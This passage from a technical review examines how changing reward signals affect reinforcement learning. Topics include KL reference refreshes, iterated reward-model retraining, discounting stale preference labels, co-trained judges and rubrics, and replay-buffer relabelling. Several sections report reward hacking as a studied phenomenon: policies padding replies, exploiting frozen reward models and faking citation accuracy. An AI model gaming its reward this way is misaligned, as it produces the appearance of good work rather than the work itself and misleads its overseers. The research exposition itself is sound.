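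Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use that second kind of average during pretraining. The model reads part of a document, writes a short thought, and then predicts the next token. The reward measures how much the thought helped:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p is the current model and p̄ is the baseline, a moving average of the model with τ = 0.999 that predicts without the thought. If the correct token has probability 0.20 under the baseline and 0.30 under the current model after the thought, the reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

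Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue against both extremes. They say the improving model would move too far from a frozen baseline for the comparison to be useful, while a baseline with no lag would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

Neither reason applies to the update actually used. The model writes several thoughts for the same text, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each thought's reward. All the thoughts share one baseline, so the subtraction cancels it. For example, if two thoughts give the correct token probabilities of 0.30 and 0.24, the difference between their rewards is the same whatever the baseline is.

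| Baseline probability | Rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.405, 0.182 | 0.223 |
| 0.28 | 0.069, −0.154 | 0.223 |

The advantages depend only on the difference, so they are the same for any value of τ, including when the baseline is frozen. The choice of τ affects the reward curve that developers see, but not what the model learns. *NOVER* proves the same for its own reward, and so leaves out the baseline.

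The lag does have an effect in *NOVER*, where the lagged model scores the reasoning, so a different lag can change which reasoning scores highest. In *RLP*, the current model scores the reasoning and its scores change at every update, which is close to having a scorer with a refresh period of 1. The method still worked, raising the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base across a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text reached 30.9%. So a reward that changes at every update isn't necessarily unstable, at least when real text supplies the correct next token. These runs were short, though. The one that produced those figures lasted roughly 1,200 updates, judging by the number of tokens, and many of the others lasted 200.

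### The KL penalty is a recomputed reward too

Many runs with a frozen scorer still contain a reward that changes. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy in effect maximises

R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The log-ratio depends on the current policy. Suppose a correct reply earns 1, β is 0.01, and the policy and the reference policy initially give the reply the same probability. If training makes the reply 148 times as likely under the policy, the log-ratio rises from 0 to 5 and the adjusted reward falls from 1 to 0.95. This is reward drift, because the same reply to the same prompt earns less than before, but here the drift is intended.

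Training programs differ in how long they reuse the log-ratio. Some compute it once when the policy generates a reply, subtract a penalty based on it from the reward, and keep the result for every gradient step on that batch. The penalty then doesn't reflect changes in the policy during those steps. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the loss instead and recomputes it at each step. The difference is small if each batch gets one step and grows as the program takes more steps on the same replies.

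The reference policy has its own refresh schedule. Copying the current policy into the reference sets every log-ratio back to zero, so a refreshed reference limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, a paper from October 2026, measured how much this matters. Their method, GGPO, uses a property of the best policy under a KL penalty, which is that all replies to a prompt have the same adjusted reward. For a group of replies with adjusted rewards Rᵢ, the loss is

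β log( mean of exp(Rᵢ/β) ) − mean of Rᵢ

which is zero only when all the Rᵢ are equal. The method recomputes the log-ratios for every batch it trains on, and the gradient flows through them, so there is no stop-gradient on the penalty.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates on mathematics problems with an answer checker and β = 0.01. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, with 32 sampled replies per problem. AGRO is a related method that minimises the variance of the same adjusted rewards.

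| Method | Fixed reference | Refreshed every 320 updates | Refreshed every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64% | 42.48% | 42.40% |
| AGRO | 41.48% | 43.86% | 45.07% |
| GGPO | 32.96% | 44.96% | 46.58% |

GGPO did 13.6 points worse with a fixed reference, while GRPO hardly changed. The fixed GGPO run used one seed, but the three seeds with a refresh every 160 updates had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Whether to refresh the reference therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the log-ratio.

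Zhang and Zhang prove that if every round reaches its best policy, n rounds with penalty strength β are equivalent to one round with strength β/n. The 50 refreshes in their run would therefore reduce the effective strength from 0.01 to 0.0002. This reduction can't account for the gap by itself, because a strength of 0.01 is already so weak that it allows the odds of a correct answer to grow by a factor of e^100.

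A more likely explanation is how GGPO weights replies. Each reply gets a share proportional to exp(Rᵢ/β), and the update raises the probability of replies whose share exceeds the group average. For example, a group of eight might have two correct replies, one of which is already 148 times as likely as under the reference.

| Reply | Log-ratio | Weight in the update | Weight just after a refresh |
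|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no more likely than before | 0 | +0.87 | +0.375 |
| Correct, already more likely | 5 | −0.12 | +0.375 |
| Each of six wrong replies | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

With the old reference, the update discourages one correct reply almost as strongly as a wrong one. A 1,000-token reply reaches a log-ratio of 5 with an average of only 0.005 per token. Refreshing the reference removes the imbalance. Zhang and Zhang did not isolate this mechanism, but it is consistent with the small effect on GRPO, where the penalty doesn't determine the weights in this way.

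The result is less reassuring for learned scorers. An answer checker has few errors to exploit, so letting the policy move far from its starting point does little harm. With a reward model, the fixed reference also slows reward hacking, and each refresh weakens that protection. Fan and colleagues refreshed their critic but left the KL reference at the starting model. Some runs don't need a KL penalty at all. In tests by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, adding one with a fixed reference lowered average accuracy from 42.2% to about 41.4%.

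A refresh period copied from another paper may let the model change much more or much less between refreshes than it did there, because batch sizes and learning rates differ. In the audio experiment, 200 updates cover 1,600 questions, while in the GGPO runs 160 updates cover 5,120 prompts. The audio experiment's learning rate was also ten times the one used for *RLP*.

### What each schedule costs

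Suppose a batch contains eight questions with eight replies each, and the training program takes four gradient steps on it. A live judge that always uses the current policy has to score all 64 replies before each step. A refreshed copy can score them once if it isn't refreshed partway through the batch. Stored scores require no scoring passes during training.

| Scorer | Passes per batch with one score per reply | Passes per batch with all pairs compared in both orders | Extra copy of the model |
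|---|---|---|---|
| Live judge | 256 | 1,792 | No |
| Refreshed copy | 64 | 448 | Yes |
| Stored scores | 0 | 0 | No |

Stored scores work only for replies that already exist. If the policy keeps writing new replies, the team can store a correct answer or a majority label for each question in advance, but not a judgment of each reply's reasoning.

The refresh period barely affects the compute required. A copy refreshed every 50 updates scores as many replies as one refreshed every 1,000, so refreshing more often adds only the copying and any guard test. The number of comparisons matters far more. Fan and colleagues use 56 critic passes per question, or 448 per update. Over 6,400 updates, that comes to 2.9 million critic passes, compared with about 410,000 replies from the policy. Comparing each pair once would halve the number of critic passes, but a bias towards the first reply would no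 longer cancel out.

Scoring passes also differ in how much compute they take. The proxy in *NOVER* reads each piece of reasoning with the reference answer and generates no text, so scoring takes only about 5% of training time. The audio critic writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Training took three to four days on eight H200 GPUs, but Fan and colleagues don't report how long a matched run without the critic would take.

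A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, and a separate KL reference takes another 14 GB. *NOVER* avoids most of this memory use by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, on top of a shared base model. The adapter has about 0.4% as many parameters as the full model, so a lagged copy of it would take less than 60 MB.

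## Retraining the reward model on new feedback

If a policy that wrongly favours padded replies is copied into the scorer, the new scorer will favour them too, because copying adds no information about what people want. Retraining the reward model on new feedback can correct such a mistake, because the feedback comes from outside the loop, from people, an answer-checking program or retrieved documents. The reward still drifts, but retraining is meant to bring the proxy reward closer to the true reward.

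### Why reward models lose accuracy

A reward model usually learns from replies that the policy wrote before training. Suppose these replies were 50 to 200 words long, and people preferred the longer ones because they were more complete. The reward model may learn that every extra word helps. Training then pushes the policy towards 600-word replies that are mostly padding. The data contains no evidence against the reward model's scores for these replies, because nobody has compared a 300-word reply with a 600-word one. New comparisons at these lengths would provide that evidence.

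In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. When they instead collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless rallies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score under reinforcement learning is roughly

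d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. If α is three times β, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55, and all the improvement is gone by about 403. Training the reward model on more data reduced the problem.

Companies began to retrain their reward models regularly. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. They had found that their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring replies, which were rare in the training data. Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 (2023) and trained five successive versions of the chat model.

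### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this kind of retraining removes over-optimisation or only postpones it. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each round had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
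2. A new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices.
3. The policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001.

They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for almost every method, and measured gold scores on 2,000 separate instructions.

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the original model each round, the gold score stayed positive in the fourth round even at high divergence. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

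The first design choice is which comparisons to keep. The table shows how many the reward model trains on under each option.

| Comparisons kept | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal sample from every round | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Keeping everything gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and it was already ahead in the second round. The other two options performed similarly, with the equal sample slightly better. (The latest-only option had four seeds instead of eight, so a small difference could be chance.)

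Those two options use the same amount of data, and replacing three quarters of the latest comparisons with older ones made little difference. Keeping everything therefore probably helps because it provides four times as much data, which is also Wolf and colleagues' explanation. They did not test this directly with a run that used 4,000 new comparisons in the last round. The reason matters little for most teams, since they have already paid for the old labels and reusing them only makes reward-model training longer.

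The second choice is how to combine the reward models from different rounds. The policy can train against the latest model, the average of all the models' scores, the lowest score, or a single model made by averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, training against the average or lowest score gave considerably better results, which by the fourth round came close to those from keeping all the data. Both methods require running every reward model on every reply, so the fourth round needs four times as much scoring as using one model.

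The third choice is which model the policy starts from in each round. Starting from the original model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round had often over-optimised already, and a better reward model did not repair them. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. By then their replies had also lost much of their variety, so the new reward model had few alternatives to reinforce.

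Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting the policy from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Results improved steadily over the rounds but didn't catch up with those from full restarts, and the worst runs never recovered. A full restart discards the policy's progress, so improvements carry over only through the comparisons and the reward model.

Average scores can hide disagreements between the proxy and gold models, so the team also compared their score distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between distributions. In every round, this distance grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point. But a small distance doesn't prove that the two models agree. If the gold model scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy scores them 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the rankings are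 opposite.

A converging loop would produce shrinking gains, but nothing guarantees convergence here. Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence proof by Perdomo and colleagues requires the policy's outputs to change smoothly with the reward model. A KL penalty this weak does little to ensure that.

### When to discount old comparisons

The gold model did not change during this experiment, so a comparison from the first round was still correct in the fourth. But when people's preferences change, old comparisons may teach the reward model preferences that nobody holds any more.

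Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, handle this by giving old comparisons less weight. If the current time is T and someone made a comparison at time t, its contribution to the loss is

−γ^(T − t − 1) log σ( r(preferred reply) − r(rejected reply) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, this is ordinary Bradley–Terry training. They apply the weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the formula above works for a reward model too.

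In one experiment, they divided 10,000 comparisons among 100 time steps and switched the source of the labels from one reward model to another partway through. The next table shows the new labels' share of the total weight, both with equal weights and with the experiment's γ of 0.95.

| Labels change at step | New labels' share, equal weights | New labels' share, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
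| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When preferences change at step 81, old labels outnumber new ones four to one. Ordinary DPO weights all labels equally, so it learns the old preferences if the old and new labels disagree about most pairs. Discounting older labels improved accuracy on the new preferences by as much as 20 percentage points when the change was large and late, and did as well as ordinary DPO in tests with no change. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences had changed, hardly helped.

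Discounting reduces the effective amount of data. With γ = 0.95, 100 time steps carry about as much statistical information as 39 equally weighted ones. Son and colleagues had thousands of comparisons to spare, but the loss could matter more in rounds of 1,000, where Wolf and colleagues found that data size made a large difference. With a fixed amount of drift, the error bound for discounted training shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many, rather than the four times needed for standard bounds, which assume unchanging preferences and shrink with the square root.

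An old comparison is worth keeping if people would still give the same label to the same pair of replies today, even if the current policy would never write either reply. A change in people's preferences is a reason to discount old labels.

Teams can check this assumption by asking current raters to rejudge a sample of old pairs. If the raters agree with the old labels about as often as they agree with one another, there is little sign of change. If agreement is much lower, it may be better to discount old labels on only some topics. Opinions about tone may have changed while judgments about arithmetic have not, and a single γ for all the data would discard good arithmetic comparisons. The check also helps teams choose γ. In a different experiment, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known date of the change, which a real team would have to estimate.

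### Updating the scorer throughout training

Collecting human comparisons is slow, so some methods use signals that are faster to collect and update the scorer much more often. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model for mathematics after each policy update. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to write replies and to judge them. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge alongside two other models, one that writes tasks and one that answers them. For research questions, *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the judge frozen but repeatedly rewrites the rubrics it uses.

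| Method | Signal from outside the loop | Gain over a frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Reference answers and a checking program | About 29 points in mathematics |
| Lu and colleagues | Existing preference data and checkable answers | 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Chu and colleagues | Preference data used to train the initial judge | 4.4 points on open-ended tasks |
| Shao and colleagues | Documents found by searching | Up to 2 points on research questions |

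These gains aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the frozen alternatives differ.

### Learning from checkable answers

The reward model of Hong and colleagues takes a problem, its reference answer and a reply, and estimates the probability that the reply is correct. A program could check the reply against the reference answer instead, but it often rejects correct answers in unusual formats. In a test, the program accepted 360 replies, of which 345 were correct, and rejected 204 correct replies, which made up 28% of its rejections.

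The program is therefore a good source of correct examples but a poor source of wrong ones. The team takes a reply that the program accepts, has a language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer, and trains the reward model to score the original higher. Because the two versions share much of their reasoning, this probably teaches the reward model to rely on the final answer instead of on style.

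The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. (The averages that the paper prints for the untrained and frozen-scorer Qwen models, 54.93% and 38.91%, don't match those scores.)

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checking program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
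| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, accuracy collapsed around update 120 while the average reward jumped to nearly 1, a clear sign of reward hacking. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed near 0.5.

Yet the updated reward model was barely more accurate on a fixed test, staying at about 89.7% throughout training, compared with 89.4% for the frozen one. The updates must have mattered mainly for the kinds of reply the policy was learning to write, which the fixed test doesn't contain. Joint training beat the checking program by only half a point, so a team with a reasonable checker may not need a reward model.

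### One model as player and referee

Lu and colleagues combine three kinds of task in the same training run. Some are mathematics and coding problems, with a program to check the answers. Others ask the model to score several replies whose correct ranking comes from preference data. The reward for this judging task is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

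Four replies make six pairs, so a ranking with five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order earns 4/6, or 0.67. The third kind is open-ended instructions, for which the model writes eight replies, scores them itself and uses the scores as rewards. Training on these begins only after 100 updates on the other two kinds, so that the model first gets some practice as a judge.

Trained without preference data, the model scored 62.4% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, up from 57.2% before training. Trained with preference data and checkable problems but no open-ended instructions, it scored 85.2%. A separate reward model trained on the preference data alone scored 83.6%. So most of the improvement in judging came from the preference data, and the checkable problems probably helped a little.

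On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method won 44.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 42.2% for a policy trained against the separate reward model, which was kept frozen. It also solved an average of about 10 of 60 AIME competition problems, compared with 7. But these results don't isolate the effect of updating the scorer, because the single model also trained on the judging task and the other policy did not. A cleaner comparison would score the open-ended replies with a copy of the model frozen after the first 100 updates.

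The claim that the model becomes a better judge than the reward model it replaces also needs qualifying. The 85.2% RewardBench score comes from the version that never scored its own open-ended replies, and that version won only 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Lu and colleagues don't give a RewardBench score for the version that won 44.8%.

The outside signal also doesn't cover new habits that this policy develops. The preference data come from existing public collections, so they help maintain the judge's ability to assess other models' replies. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, each new round collects labels on the policy's latest replies.

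### Labels inferred from how replies were made

Chu and colleagues do without new labels altogether. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them. The judge starts as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, and learns from two kinds of pair in which one reply should be better because of how the system produced it:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer well.
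- An answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat the Solver's direct answer, because the subtasks are easier.

These labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so training on them can't simply reinforce the judge's existing mistakes. But the assumptions behind the labels can be wrong. The team checked the labels with Claude Opus 4.8, an outside language model. In the first round, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels on the first kind of pair but only 21.1% on the second. Training uses equal numbers of each, so by this measure only about 55% of the first round's labels were right. From the fourth round, the assembled answers won more than half of their comparisons, and they later won 70 to 80%, while agreement on the first kind of pair fell to about 66%. Adding the second kind only from the fourth round would avoid most of the wrong labels, though the team did not try this.

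Despite the poor start, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten rounds. Most of the improvement came on pairs where the worse reply has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. A policy could exploit a judge that overrates elaborate replies, so this improvement may matter more for training than the small rise in average accuracy suggests.

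Performance with a frozen judge kept pace with performance under an updated judge for about three rounds, then levelled off. With the frozen judge, Qwen3-4B scored 52.7 points on tasks with checkable answers and 16.4 on open-ended ones, compared with 54.4 and 20.8 with the updated judge. Chu and colleagues explain that the Solver had reached the limit of the frozen judge's ability to tell answers apart.

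A second test, with a smaller judge, also found that updating helps, but it makes the size of the benefit less certain. Training with the frozen 3-billion-parameter judge gave a score of 19.6 points on open-ended tasks, 3.2 more than with the frozen 8-billion-parameter one. Updating the smaller judge raised the score to 22.3. Since switching to a smaller frozen judge added 3.2 points, some of the 4.4-point gain from updating the larger judge could be due to chance.

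### Rewriting the rubric

Long answers to research questions rarely have a single correct version, so Shao and colleagues score them with a separate rubric for each question. Before training, a language model searches for relevant documents and uses them to write initial criteria, all of which stay in use throughout training. At every training step, it reads the policy's latest answers and the sources the policy found, then writes new criteria. Some of these reward useful facts that only a few answers include, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

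The training program removes added criteria that give every answer the same score, then keeps those whose scores vary most, so that the rubric doesn't grow without limit. Removing a criterion that every answer meets causes only scale drift, which doesn't affect the group-relative advantages. A new criterion that gives the answers different scores can cause ranking drift, which is why it is added.

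This selection rule can drop a criterion that would be useful later. If every answer makes the same serious mistake, they all score the same on the criterion against it, so the program drops that criterion. The policy couldn't have learned from it in that group anyway, but once some answers avoid the mistake, the criterion will be missing unless the language model writes it again.

With the initial rubrics alone, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened over 2,500 updates. The outside documents also helped before any rewriting. Shao and colleagues trained an early version of their model on scientific questions for 500 updates with fixed rubrics. Rubrics based on search results raised the average score over four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7, while rubrics the language model wrote without search results raised it to 55.6.

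Almost all of this improvement came from one scientific literature benchmark. The average on the other three fell from 48.5 to 48.0 with search-based rubrics and to 46.3 with rubrics written from memory. So the search results mainly limited how much training on one kind of question worsened answers to other kinds.

A stronger judge doesn't explain most of the method's success. In the main runs, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and a smaller version of it applied them. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, did both jobs, the average rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 58.3 after 1,000 updates, compared with 59.6 in the main runs.

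## Re-scoring stored experience

Retraining a scorer doesn't change the rewards it has already given. This matters little if the training program discards each output after learning from it. But many methods, especially for games and robots, keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, because new experience is slow or expensive to collect. After several updates, the buffer can contain rewards from several versions of the scorer.

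### How old rewards distort value estimates

Most methods with a replay buffer learn a value function, a network that estimates the total future reward from each state. For a stored step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate V(s) towards

r + γ V(s′)

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a state always leads back to itself and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A constant reward r then gives the state a value of r/(1 − 0.99), or 100r. Suppose also that half the copies of this state in the buffer have a reward of 1.0 from the old scorer and half have 0.2 from the new one. The network can give the state only one value, so it settles on 60, the value for the average reward of 0.6.

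| Rewards in the buffer | Average reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Old scorer only | 1.0 | 100 |
| New scorer only | 0.2 | 20 |
| Half from each | 0.6 | 60 |

The estimate of 60 is wrong for both scorers. An error of 0.4 in the average reward becomes an error of 0.4/0.01 = 40 in the value.

Now suppose the agent can choose between this state and another self-repeating state, which both scorers rate at 0.5. The second state is worth 50, while the first is worth 20 under the new scorer, but the agent prefers the first because it estimates its value at 60. The agent keeps making this mistake until old rewards make up less than 37.5% of the first state's copies.

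Scale drift, which group-relative advantages remove, is also a problem here. If the new scorer gives every state 0.1 more than the old one, every correct value rises by 10. A state with mostly new rewards then looks better than an equally good state with mostly old ones.

### Learning only from fresh experience

Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose policy-gradient methods because the learned reward could change during training. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for simulated robots. Both are on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's experience and then discard it. Both also train a value network, but old rewards quickly disappear from its training data.

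They adjusted only one setting, the entropy bonus that keeps TRPO's actions varied. TRPO normally keeps the agent exploring by limiting the size of each update, and they warn that this may not be enough if the reward changes. An agent that has almost stopped trying other actions can't discover that one of them now earns more.

However, on-policy methods need much more experience because they discard data after one use. This is wasteful for a robot, or for any agent that learns slowly while people wait to give feedback.

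### Computing rewards on demand

A simple way to avoid reusing old rewards is to leave rewards out of the replay buffer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this with a form of deep Q-learning in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their buffer held observations and actions, and the current reward model computed the rewards each time the program sampled a batch. The buffer held a million steps of experience and the team retrained the reward model every 100,000 steps, so stored rewards would have come from about ten versions of the model.

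They also rescaled the reward model's output every 100,000 steps so that it had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on the clips people had compared. They found that deep reinforcement learning was very sensitive to the scale of the reward.

The alternative is to relabel the whole buffer after each update to the reward model. Both approaches give the same rewards, but they can require different amounts of computation. Ibarz and colleagues trained on a batch of 32 every four steps, so the program sampled 800,000 transitions between reward-model updates. Relabelling a full buffer would have meant scoring about a million transitions, a similar amount of computation. Relabelling takes less computation when the program samples each transition many times between updates.

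One outdated quantity remained in their system, the value network's previous error on each transition. The program sampled transitions with larger errors more often, so it would still rarely sample a transition with a small previous error, even if a new reward model greatly changed its reward.

The team did not test a version with outdated rewards, so the benefit of recomputing them is unknown. But another test suggests that a changing reward did little harm when the rewards in each batch were current. The team froze fully trained reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. If changes in the reward had seriously disrupted learning, these agents should have done better than those trained with a changing reward. They did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, and in three they did much worse because they exploited the frozen models' errors.

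### Relabelling the whole buffer

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made relabelling a central part of their method, which trains simulated robots from comparisons between short clips. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, and works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps, with a bonus for reaching states unlike those already in the buffer.
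2. A teacher compares pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.
3. The new reward model replaces the reward of every transition in the buffer.
4. The agent collects more experience, which the current reward model scores, and trains on random samples from the whole buffer.
5. After a set number of iterations, the program returns to step 2.

Relabelling also makes the exploration data useful for the task. Those 10,000 steps start out with novelty bonuses, which don't measure whether the robot walked well. Step 3 replaces the bonuses with task rewards.

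Lee and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on one task, training a four-legged robot to walk with 1,400 comparisons. Over ten runs, relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, the full method matched SAC trained on the true reward. An on-policy method trained on comparisons did not match the same method trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. That contrast also reflects differences in the algorithm, the exploration phase and the choice of clips, so the single-task test is better evidence for relabelling.

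A later experiment left only part of the buffer with its old labels. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) collected 50,000 transitions from a policy that acts at random. They labeled each transition with a reward of zero, trained the reward model on them, and added them to the agent's buffer. Normally, they relabeled these transitions along with the rest of the buffer after each update to the reward model. When they kept the labels at zero instead, performance on a simulated walking task got worse.

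They suggest that relabelling gradually corrects the error in the zero labels, which otherwise remains for the whole run. The true rewards of random movements were close to zero, so the errors were mostly small. By the end of the 500,000 training steps, the zero-labelled transitions made up only about a tenth of the agent's experience. A small share of wrong labels may therefore matter, though this was one task with numerical ratings as feedback, and the labels came from a blanket rule, not from an earlier version of the scorer.

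Relabelling works the same way when a language model supplies the comparisons. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a traffic-light controller for a simulated junction. Every 5,000 steps, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared descriptions of traffic and judged which better balanced traffic flow against carbon emissions. The team then retrained the reward model and relabelled the whole buffer. A run used about 20,000 judgments, of which 44% were undecided, and the judgments cost 10 to 20 US cents in total.

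The controller eventually did better than controllers trained for traffic flow alone or emissions alone. It came close to one trained on a weighted sum of the two, for which the team had tried nine weights. But it learned more slowly than any of them in the first 20,000 steps. The team suspects that the changing reward slowed it down. That would be consistent with the limits of relabelling, but the first reward models may also have been poor, and the team did no run without relabelling for comparison.

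### What relabelling cannot repair

Relabelling corrects the rewards but not the value network trained on the old ones. In the earlier example, suppose every copy of the self-repeating state now has the correct reward of 0.2. The network's estimate of the state's value is still 60, so its next target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.6. Even if the network fits every target exactly, the error shrinks by only 1% per round. The error takes 69 rounds to halve and about 370 to fall below 1.

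Ibarz and colleagues refreshed the network that computes these targets every 8,000 steps. At that rate, 69 rounds would take about 550,000 steps, while the reward model changed every 100,000 steps. They also used targets that extended three steps ahead, which would reduce the total to about 180,000 steps at best.

The state in the example leads only to itself, which is close to the worst case for how slowly errors fade. If states lead to one another, differences between their errors usually fade faster. An equal error in every state fades as slowly as in the example, but it doesn't change which action looks best. If recovery is slow, a team could train the value network on the relabelled buffer for a while before collecting more experience, or restart the network from scratch.

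Relabelling also can't supply experience that the agent never had. Suppose an early reward model gives high reward for pushing a drawer and a later one gives high reward for pulling its handle. If the agent has never pulled the handle, the buffer contains no pulls to relabel. The agent has to explore again, which is harder if its policy has already settled on pushing. A broad exploration phase like the one in *PEBBLE* reduces this risk, because the buffer then contains more than the behaviour that early reward models rewarded.

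Relabelling can spread a new mistake. If an updated reward model overrates spinning in place, relabelling immediately gives every spin in the buffer too high a reward. An on-policy agent would have to start spinning again before the mistake could affect its training. Storing the previous rewards, along with the version of the reward model that produced them, makes it possible to undo a bad update.

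### Rewards in imagined rollouts

Agents with a world model can train in simulation, so the reward they learn from may never enter the replay buffer. *Dream to Control* (2019) describes Dreamer, an agent that starts imagined sequences from states in its past experience. Its world model predicts the next states, and its reward predictor estimates a reward for each. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the second version of Dreamer, in which the world model stays fixed while the policy and value network learn from these sequences.

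The buffer still holds the real observations, actions and rewards, which train the world model. The current predictor computes new rewards for each imagined sequence, so no relabelling is necessary. If the real reward is fixed, drift in the predicted reward mostly means the predictor is getting more accurate.

The value network can still be out of date. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), which uses a Dreamer-style agent with imagined sequences of 15 steps, gives the value target as

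Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the imagined reward, cₜ predicts whether the episode continues, and λ sets how much the target relies on further imagined rewards instead of on the value network. Even with λ = 1, the imagined sequence is finite, and the value network estimates everything after it ends. In the self-repeating state, 15 correct rewards of 0.2 add up to about 2.8 after discounting. The outdated estimate of 60 adds another 51.6, for a total of 54.4. The error falls from 40 to about 34, much faster than with one-step targets but far from a full correction.

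If the rewards in the buffer came from a learned reward model, the world model must be trained on relabelled data too. Otherwise its reward predictor learns the average of the old and new scores, 0.6 in the example, and every imagined sequence repeats the error.

### What MuZero's Reanalyse recomputes

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, plays games by searching through possible moves with a learned model. The search usually finds better moves than the policy network alone, so its results become training targets for that network. A search from early in training soon becomes outdated. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced a variant called Reanalyze (later spelled Reanalyse), which repeats the search on old positions with the latest weights.

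| Quantity | What Reanalyse does with it |
|---|---|
| Observations and actions | Keeps them |
| Rewards received in the game | Keeps them |
| Rewards predicted during the search | Computes them with the current model |
| Target for the policy | Recomputes it by repeating the search |
| Target for the value | Keeps the next few real rewards and recomputes the estimate of what follows |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Reanalyse as reusing the observations and actions and refreshing the supervision attached to them. However, Reanalyse keeps the real rewards, which are also part of the supervision, so it is not relabelling in the sense used for *PEBBLE*. Replacing the real rewards with the model's predictions would discard reliable data.

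In the 2019 version, the value target for Atari is

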